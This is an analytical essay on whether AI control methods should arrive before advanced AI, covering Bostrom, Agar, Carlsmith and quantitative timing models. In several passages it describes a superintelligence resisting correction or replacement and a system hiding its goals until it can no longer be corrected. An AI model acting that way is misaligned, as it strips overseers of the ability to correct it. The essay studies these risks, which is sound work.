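# Safety Before Capability: Does the Order of Arrival Matter More Than the Date of Advanced AI?

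## What it means for control to come before capability

In the study of AI risk, sequencing means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The question is usually whether a dependable way of controlling AI will arrive before AI that is at least as capable as people. Public debate is mostly about when such AI will arrive, but people who think in terms of sequencing ask what else will exist by then, and some of them think this could matter more than the date.

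Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Superintelligence may follow AGI quickly, because AI research is itself intellectual work. An AGI could help design a better system, which could then help design an even better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

The control problem is the problem of ensuring that an AI system more capable than people does what its makers, or humanity, intend. Part of the difficulty is writing those intentions down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) centres on this problem. One of his examples, repeated by his critic Nicholas Agar in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), is a machine with the goal of making people smile, which might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. The general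 worry rests on two theses, which Betz (2017) sets out in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence does not fix goals, so a very able system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with quite different goals would all have reason to acquire resources, at people's expense if necessary.

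### Why a late solution may not help

Engineers usually learn control from failure. A bridge falls, an inquiry finds out why, and the next bridge stands. This works only if someone is left in a position to build the next bridge. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would end that position, because it would prevent people from replacing it or changing what it wants. Humanity, Bostrom writes, would probably "only get one chance". The general point was already in Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), where the futility of trial and error is one of the features that set existential risks apart. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

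*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about putting control before capability. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning to tame owls first. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock leaves to search for one. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming and find it very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle, but the elder has a point, which recurs in nearly every serious objection to putting safety first.

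### Four outcomes and two orders

Leave dates aside and ask only what exists in the end. Either AGI arrives or it does not, and the same goes for a method of controlling it, which gives four outcomes:

- Neither ever arrives.
- Only the method arrives: people learn how to control AGI and never build it.
- Only AGI arrives, and nobody ever learns to control it.
- Both arrive.

The thesis about sequencing concerns whether control or AGI arrives first. Moving AGI ten years earlier or later without changing that order would change how long people wait for new medicine and how long the world is exposed to its other dangers, such as nuclear war. The thesis is that reversing the order while keeping AGI's date fixed can change the outcome more than those ten years would.

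The order of arrival matters a great deal only if AGI without a method of control would probably go badly and nobody could repair the damage afterwards. If both conditions hold fully, "AGI first, control later" is hardly possible, because nobody would be left after the failure to find the method, and the outcome would be "only AGI arrives". People could reach control by that route only with luck, for instance if the first systems happened to behave well or were weak enough to contain while researchers finished developing the method.

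Agar thinks the whole concern is misplaced. He divides unsolved technical problems into those that people can rationally expect to solve and those that they cannot. He supposes that nobody in early 2016 could build a battery to take an electric car 600 kilometres, but battery designers only had to keep doing what they were already doing to get there. People cannot rationally expect to bring home a live Tyrannosaurus by time machine, because no existing trend leads to it. Agar puts the control problem in the first group. He argues that AI systems will acquire agency (the capacity to form plans about the world and carry them out) only gradually. IBM's Watson, for example, beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 but could not have planned a trip to any of the cities it named. He concludes that progress in AI will bring the solution along with the problem, and that delaying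 AI only delays the solution.

The comparison is flawed because a battery designer who falls short at 550 kilometres can try again next year, while the developers of advanced AI may not get a second try. Agar gives reasons to expect a solution eventually, but the thesis concerns whether it comes in time. Bostrom had already granted in a 2014 commentary that the control problem "should be solvable in principle" and located the danger in the timing. Agar's point about degrees is better. If agency does grow slowly, people can watch weak systems misbehave before strong ones exist, and the single fateful first try becomes more like many smaller tries.

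### Three policies that are easy to confuse

Delaying capability, speeding up safety work and slowing all research are all seen as cautious, but they affect the order of arrival differently. Suppose AGI is ten years away and a method of control is fifteen (the numbers are invented). Delaying AGI by six years would put control first, as would speeding up safety work so that it takes only nine years. Running all research at half speed would put AGI twenty years away and control thirty, which would lengthen the dangerous interval between them from five years to ten. A general slowdown therefore delays both without changing their order, unless something outside the laboratory that affects safety, such as diplomacy, continues at its old pace.

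The calculation for delaying capability is too simple, though, because it assumes that the delay wouldn't slow safety work. If safety researchers need advanced systems to experiment on, as the sparrows needed an owl, then delaying AGI by six years also delays the method of control, and the policy works only if that second delay is less than a year. How much delaying AGI would slow safety work is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about delay is over the answer.

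Accounts differ on which policy Bostrom wanted. Agar takes him to be urging a delay of human-level AI until someone solves the control problem. According to The Register (2015), which reported Bostrom's own remarks, he opposed stopping AI research and was mainly concerned that almost nobody had worked on control. Both accounts can be true, since delaying human-level AI is not the same as stopping all AI research. But a government that followed Agar's account would impose restrictions, while one that followed The Register's would fund research.

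### Staying ahead at every level

The discussion so far has simplified by giving AGI and the method of control one arrival date each. AI systems gain abilities release by release, sooner in some fields than in others, and a safety method that works on this year's systems may fail on next year's. It makes more sense to say that a method works up to some level of capability, above which nobody should trust it.

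The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, builds a simple model on this. Put AI capability on a single line. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Write F(t) for the frontier at time t and R(t) for the top of the safety range, and the condition is

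F(t) ≤ R(t) at every time t,

all the way up to superintelligence, if people choose to go that far. Power in this model includes what people allow a system to do as well as what it is able to do. A developer can therefore leave its safety range without training anything new, simply by giving an existing model more access.

Whether the condition holds depends on three things, which Carlsmith calls security factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and it raises R. It includes better ways of shaping a system's motives and tighter limits on what the system could do if its motives turned out wrong. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves, which means knowing where F and R are. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe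 enough for a stated use. Capability restraint is the ability to slow, steer or stop capability development when safety requires it, and it holds F down. One company can exercise restraint alone, several can agree on it, or a government can impose it by limiting access to computing power.

Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anything touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they need the discipline to stand still until the slime has melted (capability restraint). The four outcomes leave out risk evaluation, but explorers with an excellent lamp and perfect patience still die if they cannot see the slime. If a complete method of control either exists or does not, there is little to measure, but if a method works only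 up to a point, somebody has to know where that point is.

Researchers who keep control ahead of capability one level at a time have a smaller problem to solve at each level, but they have to solve a new one every time capability advances. They need a method good enough for the next step rather than a theory, completed before anyone builds an AGI, of how to control a superintelligence. They can also use the systems they have already made safe to look for that method. Carlsmith is especially interested in one intermediate goal, an AI system that people can trust to do safety research. Because researchers can practise on weaker systems first, the elder sparrow's objection and Agar's both lose much of their force.

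Solving safety level by level does not remove the danger of a late solution, but moves it to higher levels of capability. *Superintelligence* allows only one try. With a level-by-level approach, people may survive a mistake with a weak system and learn from it, but the margin for error shrinks as systems grow stronger. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, describes a final stage when so much happens so fast that developers probably could not recover from a major error. They must have met the central safety challenges by then. The essay also acknowledges that any such ladder of safeguards assumes that risk and capability rise together fairly predictably. If capability instead jumped several levels at once, the series of small tries would become a single large one.

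Carlsmith acknowledges that the model is crude. Capability has many dimensions. Safety is a matter of probability, so the height of R depends on how much risk one accepts, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default would set no upper limit. There are also many developers, each with its own frontier and range, and one developer's caution does not make a careless developer safe. But the model does allow for the possibility that R might never reach superintelligence, which the word "solution" tends to hide. Enough restraint would then still avoid disaster, but it would mean giving up some of the main benefits, a result that Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure".

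Of the three policies, speeding up safety work is safety progress and delaying capability is a form of restraint. Carlsmith, who now works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes for himself, wants both. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues for restraint because safety progress takes time at each stage, even if AI systems do most of the safety work. He also disagrees there with campaigners who would all but give up technical safety research and put nearly everything into restraint. That seems right on the model's own terms, since restraint allows more time for safety work but R doesn't change if nobody does that work.

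### Where the idea came from

The underlying principle, differential technological development, dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper. It is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom thought that probably nobody can prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He wanted defences against self-replicating nanomachines in place before many powers could build the machines, and vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, which may surprise readers of his later book. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with the other risks in the meantime.

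Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to AI itself. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) presented what he called Friendly AI as a precaution against the global danger from AI beyond the human level. A standard AI textbook, quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, reports his view that designers should build in the desire not to harm humans from the start. *Superintelligence* later combined the two ideas. It restated the 2002 principle with special weight on existential risks and argued that control has to be ready first. Bostrom wrote in the 2014 commentary that "our wisdom must precede our technology".

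The question became practical in 2026, when AI began to speed up AI research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises findings by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance behind roughly 80% of the speed-up. The 80% is tentative, and estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but called on the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (*We Must Pace the Frontier,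 Part 2*, 2026).

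## The philosophical argument: why order can outweigh date

Bostrom makes the case for sequencing in pieces, over more than ten years of writing. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Unless technological progress stops altogether, somebody will probably build superintelligence sooner or later.
2. Superintelligence is much more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives before a method of control than if it arrives after one, and nobody could undo that catastrophe.
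3. A catastrophe would cost humanity its entire future, while a delay costs only what people would have enjoyed in the meantime.
4. People can do something about the order.

If all of this is true, some delay in advanced AI is worth accepting to make control more likely to come first. How much delay depends on how much more likely it makes that outcome, and on moral assumptions that matter more than they first seem to.

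### Would somebody build it anyway?

Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that if superintelligence is possible, it will probably come eventually, so humanity will have to take the gamble at some point. Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, *The strategic picture* (2014), has a more careful version, called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

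People often take this as a reason to give up on steering technology. Bostrom points out that researchers raise the futility objection against funding cuts but almost never against funding increases, although extra money is just as pointless if the work will get done regardless. Self-interest may explain the double standard, but he also offers a more respectable reason. If a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone no matter who develops it, even a fairly altruistic country might as well take the benefit.

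The objection still fails, because the conjecture doesn't specify when technologies arrive or in what order. It holds whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or in 2130, long after the control problem has been solved. Funding and regulation can still affect when a technology arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then. The inevitability premise serves only to rule out never building superintelligence. Someone who thinks humanity could abstain permanently can accept the other premises and still prefer abstaining.

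### Ten million years for one percentage point

The loss from delay looks enormous if one counts every potential life. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom points out that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could be using. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about ten trillion. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If the people were computer simulations with experiences like ours, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

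Numbers like these seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because what matters is the waste as a share of the total. Let p be the probability that humanity survives to settle space, T the number of years for which the resources last, and d the delay in years. If the resources drain away at a steady rate, the expected value of the future is proportional to

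p × (1 − d/T).

Galaxies last for billions of years, so we can set T at one billion years. A delay of ten million years then wastes 1% of the total, which is about as bad as losing one percentage point of p when p is close to 1. When p is lower, a percentage point is a larger share of it and justifies a longer delay. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Ord (2020) later estimated in *The precipice* that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion, which would make a percentage point worth roughly fifty million years of delay.

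The delays people argue about last years or decades, and on this accounting they lose almost no value. If T is one billion years, a ten-year delay makes up for that loss if it lowers existential risk by one part in a hundred million.

The result depends, though, on an ethics that is impersonal, counting people who may never exist as well as those who already do. This ethics must also add up welfare, so that a life counts for no less because there are many others, and it must not value a benefit less just because it comes later. Bostrom doesn't think one has to be a utilitarian to get this result, since someone who cares about friendship, knowledge or noble character can get it too if more of these things is better. He also thinks the result survives some discounting of the future.

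I would trust that last claim much less if the discount rate is constant. At 1% a year, a delay of d years multiplies the value of the future by e^(−0.01d), so raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% justifies about two years of waiting instead of many millions. Raising it from 50% to 60% still justifies about eighteen years. Constant discounting therefore undermines the argument only for extremely long delays, and a person who discounts can still favour a decade's delay if it greatly reduces the risk.

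Those who consider only the interests of people already alive have a further reason to want advanced AI sooner, since some of those people will die of old age while waiting for it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) distinguishes the aim that life from Earth eventually reaches its full potential from the aim that this happens soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of it. The paper leaves each actor to weigh these aims according to its own values.

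The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives this period, it will be safe for good. Suppose instead that every century carries the same 10% risk of extinction. The expected future is then nine centuries long, and eliminating this century's risk lengthens it to ten. That gain is well worth having, but it isn't astronomical. The stakes are enormous only if a controlled superintelligence would eliminate most other risks, as Bostrom believes, so this argument for caution depends on a lot of optimism about what happens afterwards.

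*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises a related doubt. Concentrating on existential risk alone makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, but the paper rejects three possible reasons for believing this. Futures in which humanity survives may differ enormously, depending on which values, institutions and distributions of power become fixed during the coming century. Developing safety before capability is therefore not enough to ensure a good future. Bostrom had already listed a superintelligence that serves only its creators as one way to fail, and this could happen even if they had solved the control problem perfectly.

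### State risk and step risk

Even if delay wastes almost nothing, it leaves the world exposed to its other dangers for longer. To deal with this, Bostrom separates two kinds of risk in *The strategic picture*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs a state risk, and so does a world of rival nuclear powers. A step risk comes from a transition and ends with it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast doesn't halve it. There is always a reason to escape a state risk quickly, but, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* puts it, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step.

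Bostrom treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, at least if the final transition is fast. The danger then depends mainly on how well people have prepared, and hardly at all on whether the transition takes milliseconds or hours. He also thinks a world frozen at its present technology would be very unlikely to suffer an existential catastrophe within a decade. Ten years of preparation would therefore add little state risk and could remove a good deal of step risk.

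McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimates this roughly, using Ord's figures for the other dangers. The risk of existential catastrophe per century is about 1 in 10,000 from natural disasters and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together, these state risks come to about 0.003% a year. For AI, McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that fifty years of research would bring this close to zero. The risk from AI would then fall by an average of one percentage point a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

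The percentage point comes from dividing one guess by another. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the benefit of delay would still exceed the state risks.

Other new technologies are a more serious problem, because they bring step risks of their own. McAleese adds up engineered pandemics (1 in 30 this century), unforeseen dangers and other risks from human activity to get about 8%, close to the 10% he uses for AI, and concludes that delay might then increase total risk. But on his own numbers, delay still reduces total risk if the 8% is spread evenly over the century. Each year of waiting then adds 0.08 percentage points of risk, about a twelfth of what he expects a year of safety research to remove. Delay would increase total risk only if the other dangers are concentrated in the near future, or if safety research is far less productive than he supposes.

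*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, includes a stranger objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a lifeless star system and a spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been. So the dangers that come before AI may be much worse than they look, which would make waiting less safe than Bostrom thinks. Readers replied that the hard step may be behind us, for instance the origin of cells, and that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading through space. I don't think the argument is strong, but it challenges the right premise, that waiting is safe.

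### Which dangerous technology should come first?

In 2003 Bostrom used the order of arrival to argue for haste. Advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, could make terrible weapons. A superintelligence could protect people against nanotechnology, but not vice versa. Humanity would therefore face one danger if superintelligence came first, and both in turn if nanotechnology did. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

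In an example with invented numbers, nanotechnology carries a 10% risk and superintelligence 30%. The total risk is 30% if superintelligence comes first and 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) if nanotechnology does. But if the nanotechnology-first order takes longer, and safety researchers use the extra years to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 20%, the total for that order falls to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), which makes it the safer of the two.

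In *The strategic picture*, Bostrom points out that the case for haste assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it comes. He now thought the risk would fall considerably over several decades. Research on control was very young, with most of its best ideas less than about ten years old, so extra time could bring a lot of progress. Humanity might also become more peaceful, better coordinated and saner, though he left it to the reader how optimistic to be about that. Some of the relevant technologies, such as better surveillance and lie detection, could help states trust each other but could also help a tyranny last for ever. Order matters more than date in both works, but his estimate of how much waiting would help had changed.

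Racing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology leaves less time for safety research. McAleese prefers to get the same order by slowing nanotechnology and other dangerous technologies as well. This applies differential technological development to all of them at once, and he admits that the coordination may be hard.

### A worked example

A simple model makes it possible to put numbers on a change of order. Suppose that a method of control ("safety") arrives at random at a rate of 0.05 a year and superintelligence ("capability") at a rate of 0.10 a year. The average waits are twenty and ten years. If the two arrivals are independent, the probability that safety comes first is its share of the combined rate:

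0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3.

| Policy | Safety rate | Capability rate | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| All research at half speed | 0.025 | 0.05 | 33% |
| Capability at half speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Safety at double speed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Capability held back for five years | 0.05 | 0, then 0.10 | 48% |

The chance that safety arrives during the five-year delay is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. In the other 78% of cases, the race starts again and safety has a one in three chance of arriving first, which adds another 26 percentage points.

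Slowing everything equally leaves the order unchanged. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, which would be no different from relabelling the clock. Doubling the safety rate raises the chance that safety comes first as much as halving the capability rate does, without changing the expected date of superintelligence. For the same average delay, pausing capability research at the start works better than slowing it. Halving the capability rate adds ten years to the average wait and gives a 50% chance that safety comes first, whereas a fixed ten-year delay gives about 60%, because slowed capability research can still succeed early by luck.

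The value of a fixed delay also depends on how fast research is going. If both rates were twice as high, the same five years would raise the chance from 33% to about 60%, because safety researchers would get more done in that time. At the original rates, reaching 90% through delay alone would take about 38 years.

The model leaves out a lot, including the way research accumulates. A field that has worked on a problem for thirty years is usually closer to solving it than one that has just started, but in the model both have the same chance of solving it each year. The two rates can also respond differently to the same change. Bostrom's example is cognitive enhancement, or making people cleverer. He expected it to speed up both kinds of research but to help safety more, because he thought control depends on foresight and theoretical insight while AI development relies heavily on experiment.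 If safety research is mostly experimental too, as it is in Carlsmith's level-by-level approach, most of that advantage disappears.

### Technology coupling

The most dangerous simplification is to assume that technologies develop independently. Two technologies are coupled when developing one has a robust tendency to lead to the other, because it requires the other first or makes the other an obvious next step. In *The strategic picture*, Bostrom advises considering what a technology is coupled to before pursuing it.

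Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Even if an emulation would be easier to control than an artificial system, since it might keep human motives, trying to develop it sooner could lead to a more dangerous outcome. The research would produce data about how the cortex is organised, and somebody could use the data to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows techniques from the brain without faithfully copying any particular brain. Bostrom suspects that neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous than AI from ordinary computer science, which is what would have arrived without the push for emulation.

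If emulation succeeded, the emulations would probably go on to develop artificial superintelligence, and humanity would face a second transition. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 27*, that transition might be gentler, since the emulations in charge would already be fast and numerous. It is unclear whether two smaller transitions would be safer than one large one. Emulation looks better the more pessimistic one is about ordinary people solving the control problem.

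Coupling between safety and capability can be put into the worked example directly. Let k be the fraction of its normal speed at which safety research continues while capability is on hold. After a five-year delay, the chance that safety comes first is

1 − (2/3) × e^(−0.25k).

With k = 1, safety research doesn't need new systems at all, and the answer is still 48%. With k = 0.5, it is 41%. With k = 0, safety research stops whenever capability does, and the answer is 33%, so the delay achieves nothing.

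Safety work can also speed up capability, if safety methods make AI more useful and so help its developers. Doubling the safety rate raised the chance that safety comes first from 33% to 50% when the capability rate stayed at 0.10. If the same work also raises the capability rate to 0.15, the chance is only 40%, and at 0.20 it is back to 33%. In the extreme case where people can find a method of control only by studying a finished superintelligence, safety never comes first, regardless of which work people slow or fund.

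### Second-guessing

There is also an argument that people who fear a technology should start building it at once. Bostrom finds it in the writings of Eric Drexler, who applied it to nanotechnology, and Betz restates it for superintelligence. The premises are that the risks are great and that reducing them will take long, serious preparation. Society will prepare only when it takes the prospect seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed, because the supporting technologies are still primitive, and this gives society more time to prepare.

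Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning second-guessing. People who use it assume that others are irrational and try to steer them by their biases instead of giving them the honest case. Some go further and welcome moderate disasters because these might frighten people into preventing a large one, which is a more callous version of the same reasoning. Bostrom doubts that anyone can predict such effects far ahead, and worries that if everybody reasons like this, nobody will be able to believe what anyone else says.

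The argument has a gap even if one doesn't mind the manipulation. An early start may lengthen the period of preparation, but it also brings the end of that period closer and loses the thinking that a few specialists would have done before the public took notice. The argument also stops applying once a large research effort exists and the public has noticed it, because going faster would then raise no further alarm.

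### Agar's objection

Agar thinks people can expect a solution without delaying AI, and he accuses Bostrom of confusing two claims. He accepts the first, that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of exterminating humanity. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Only the second claim would justify delay, and Agar thinks Bostrom's ingenious stories about machines escaping from boxes do nothing to support it.

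Since he expects agency to grow gradually, he thinks the makers of the first, clumsy agents will have many chances to correct their mistakes. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, somebody will notice and fix it. If a cancer research system forms the goal of giving people cancer, people will notice when it starts recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers will also have access to the systems' code, he argues, while parents raise most children successfully without any such access. As the systems become more capable, engineers can keep correcting their motives, and many such systems can keep each other in check.

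The best reply is still that a solution has to come in time. In the worked example, a method of control that arrives at a constant rate of 0.05 a year is certain to arrive eventually, but two times out of three it comes after advanced AI.

The second chances are also less reassuring than they look. Clumsy systems are easy to correct because they are bad at hiding their goals. A system that could foresee correction would have a reason to behave well until nobody could correct it, so its good record up to then would be weak evidence that it was safe. Engineers also cannot simply rewrite the offending lines of code, as Agar imagines, because modern AI systems learn their behaviour in training and have no readable line that states a goal.

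He also compares AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the risk of a heart attack that day but is still rational because the benefits are larger. But this compares jogging with never jogging, while the question about order is whether to see a doctor first. A person with chest pains who waits a week for the appointment loses very little of the benefit of jogging.

Only one part of Agar's case still stands, the claim that holding back AI holds back the solution just as much. If that is true, k is zero and his conclusion follows, at least for delay, but even a moderate k would make him wrong.

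### If failures are recoverable

Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe when capability comes first and a 5% chance when safety does. With the rates in the example, the overall risk is 35%, and a five-year delay with no coupling lowers it to about 28%. If people could recover from nine in ten catastrophes, the same delay would lower the risk of permanent catastrophe by only about 0.7 percentage points.

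On the impersonal view without discounting, that improvement still easily justifies the wait, since it is more than forty times the state risk that five years would add on McAleese's figures. But someone who discounts the future at 1% a year would now refuse, because the improvement is worth less than one year of waiting to them, compared with up to ten when no failure was recoverable. If every failure were recoverable, putting control first would be an ordinary question of engineering costs, like how much to spend on testing a car before selling it. So the argument weakens gradually as failures become easier to repair. It depends much more on the worst failures than on typical ones, and a long record of small, fixable accidents does not rule out one that nobody can fix.

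### If nobody can recognise a solution

The argument so far has assumed that people would know when safety had arrived. In practice, they would know only that a method had passed whatever tests they could think of. Suppose that one proposed method in ten works, and that the tests pass every method that works and one in five of those that don't. Of a hundred proposals, ten good ones and eighteen bad ones would pass, so a method that passed would have only a 36% chance of working. If the tests passed just one bad method in fifty, that chance would be about 85%.

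A bad control method that passes its tests may be worse than no method, because developers who wrongly believe they have a solution lose a reason to hold back. Extra time is then useful mainly if people spend some of it on better tests. If no test short of building a superintelligence could separate good methods from bad ones, nobody could follow the instruction to "wait until control is solved". People could only abstain from building one, or try methods on systems weak enough that a failure is survivable and hope that the results carry over to stronger ones.

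Bostrom asks only for a design reliable enough to recognise its own failings, since a superintelligence with sound fundamentals would gradually repair the rest. Designers would then have less to get right in advance, but before switching the system on, they would still have to tell sound fundamentals from ones that only appear sound.

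## Timing models: how long one decision-maker should wait

Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how long a single decision-maker should wait before launching superintelligence, assuming they control the launch and have no rivals. In most of their models, the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe falls gradually as safety research continues, so safety has no single date of arrival. Meanwhile, something else gets worse with every year of waiting. The best time to launch is when the harm from waiting another year would equal the benefit. The answers range from launching at once to waiting for centuries, largely because the modellers count different things as harms of waiting.

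### The basic trade-off

Binder built the simplest of these models in 2021. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls it "minimalist". Let m be the yearly risk of a catastrophe from other causes, which a controlled superintelligence would eliminate, and let p(t) be the risk of launching at time t. Safety research reduces the launch risk from its initial level p₀ at a steady rate r, so p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Things go well only if humanity survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds, so the decision-maker should choose t to maximise

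e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by about r × p(t). It costs about m × (1 − p(t)), since a catastrophe during the wait destroys only those futures in which the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens at

p* = m / (m + r).

The initial risk affects how long it takes to get down to p*, but not p* itself. The wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years, or zero if the risk is already at p* or below. With safety improving at 10% a year, the formula gives:

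| Yearly background risk | Launch once the risk has fallen to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years | 74 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 9 years |

The smallest background risk is McAleese's figure for state risks. Spreading his figures for all dangers other than AI evenly over the century gives about 0.1% a year. The largest, 2.5%, is the yearly chance of death for a person who can expect to live another forty years, not an existential risk. So at a 20% launch risk, somebody who wants humanity to survive should wait thirty years, while somebody who wants only to survive personally should launch today.

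In the model, life before the launch has negligible value. This assumption is reasonable for humanity if its future is very long, but less reasonable for a person with forty good years left.

Binder concluded from the gap between the two thresholds that publishing a safety technique might increase existential risk, if it makes a launch safe enough for a selfish government but not yet for humanity. This cannot happen in the model as it stands. A government facing a 1% yearly risk of destruction will launch anyway once the launch risk falls to 9%, so a technique that cuts that risk straight from 12% to 8% only makes it launch sooner and more safely. Publishing could increase existential risk only if the government would otherwise have lost its chance to launch, for instance because a more patient one replaced it.

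The steady decline of one percentage point a year is also a guess. McAleese notes that progress may slow because researchers solve the easiest problems first, but may speed up as their numbers grow and as AI systems come to resemble the eventual superintelligence, which makes experiments more relevant. He assumes that these effects roughly cancel out, so his launch risk falls in a straight line. On that assumption and his figures for the other dangers, the best wait is the full fifty years, until the launch risk is gone. If the initial 50% risk instead falls by 2% of its current level each year, which is just as fast at first, the best wait is more than 120 years and ends with a 4% risk.

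### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper develops the individual's side of this calculation. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal view for later work that he says may never get done. The choice of view matters because, on the impersonal reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, he would accept a delay of millions of years to gain one percentage point of safety.

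About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he supposes, people have forty years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch carries a risk x of killing everybody at once, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

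(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. The condition is then x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only twenty years of life, at the same quality, it drops to 33%.

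"Now or never" isn't the real choice, so Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall with time, as Binder does, but also counts the years people live before the launch. The best moment to launch is when the risk reaches

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these optimal waits:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
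|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who reran the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

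Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk hardly falls, waiting means dying of old age for almost no gain in safety, and p* is close to the 97% cut-off. If the risk falls quickly, p* is low, but researchers reach it within a year or two. Waits are long when progress is between these extremes. For a launch risk that starts at 80%, the wait peaks at about twenty years, when safety improves by 2% or 3% a year.

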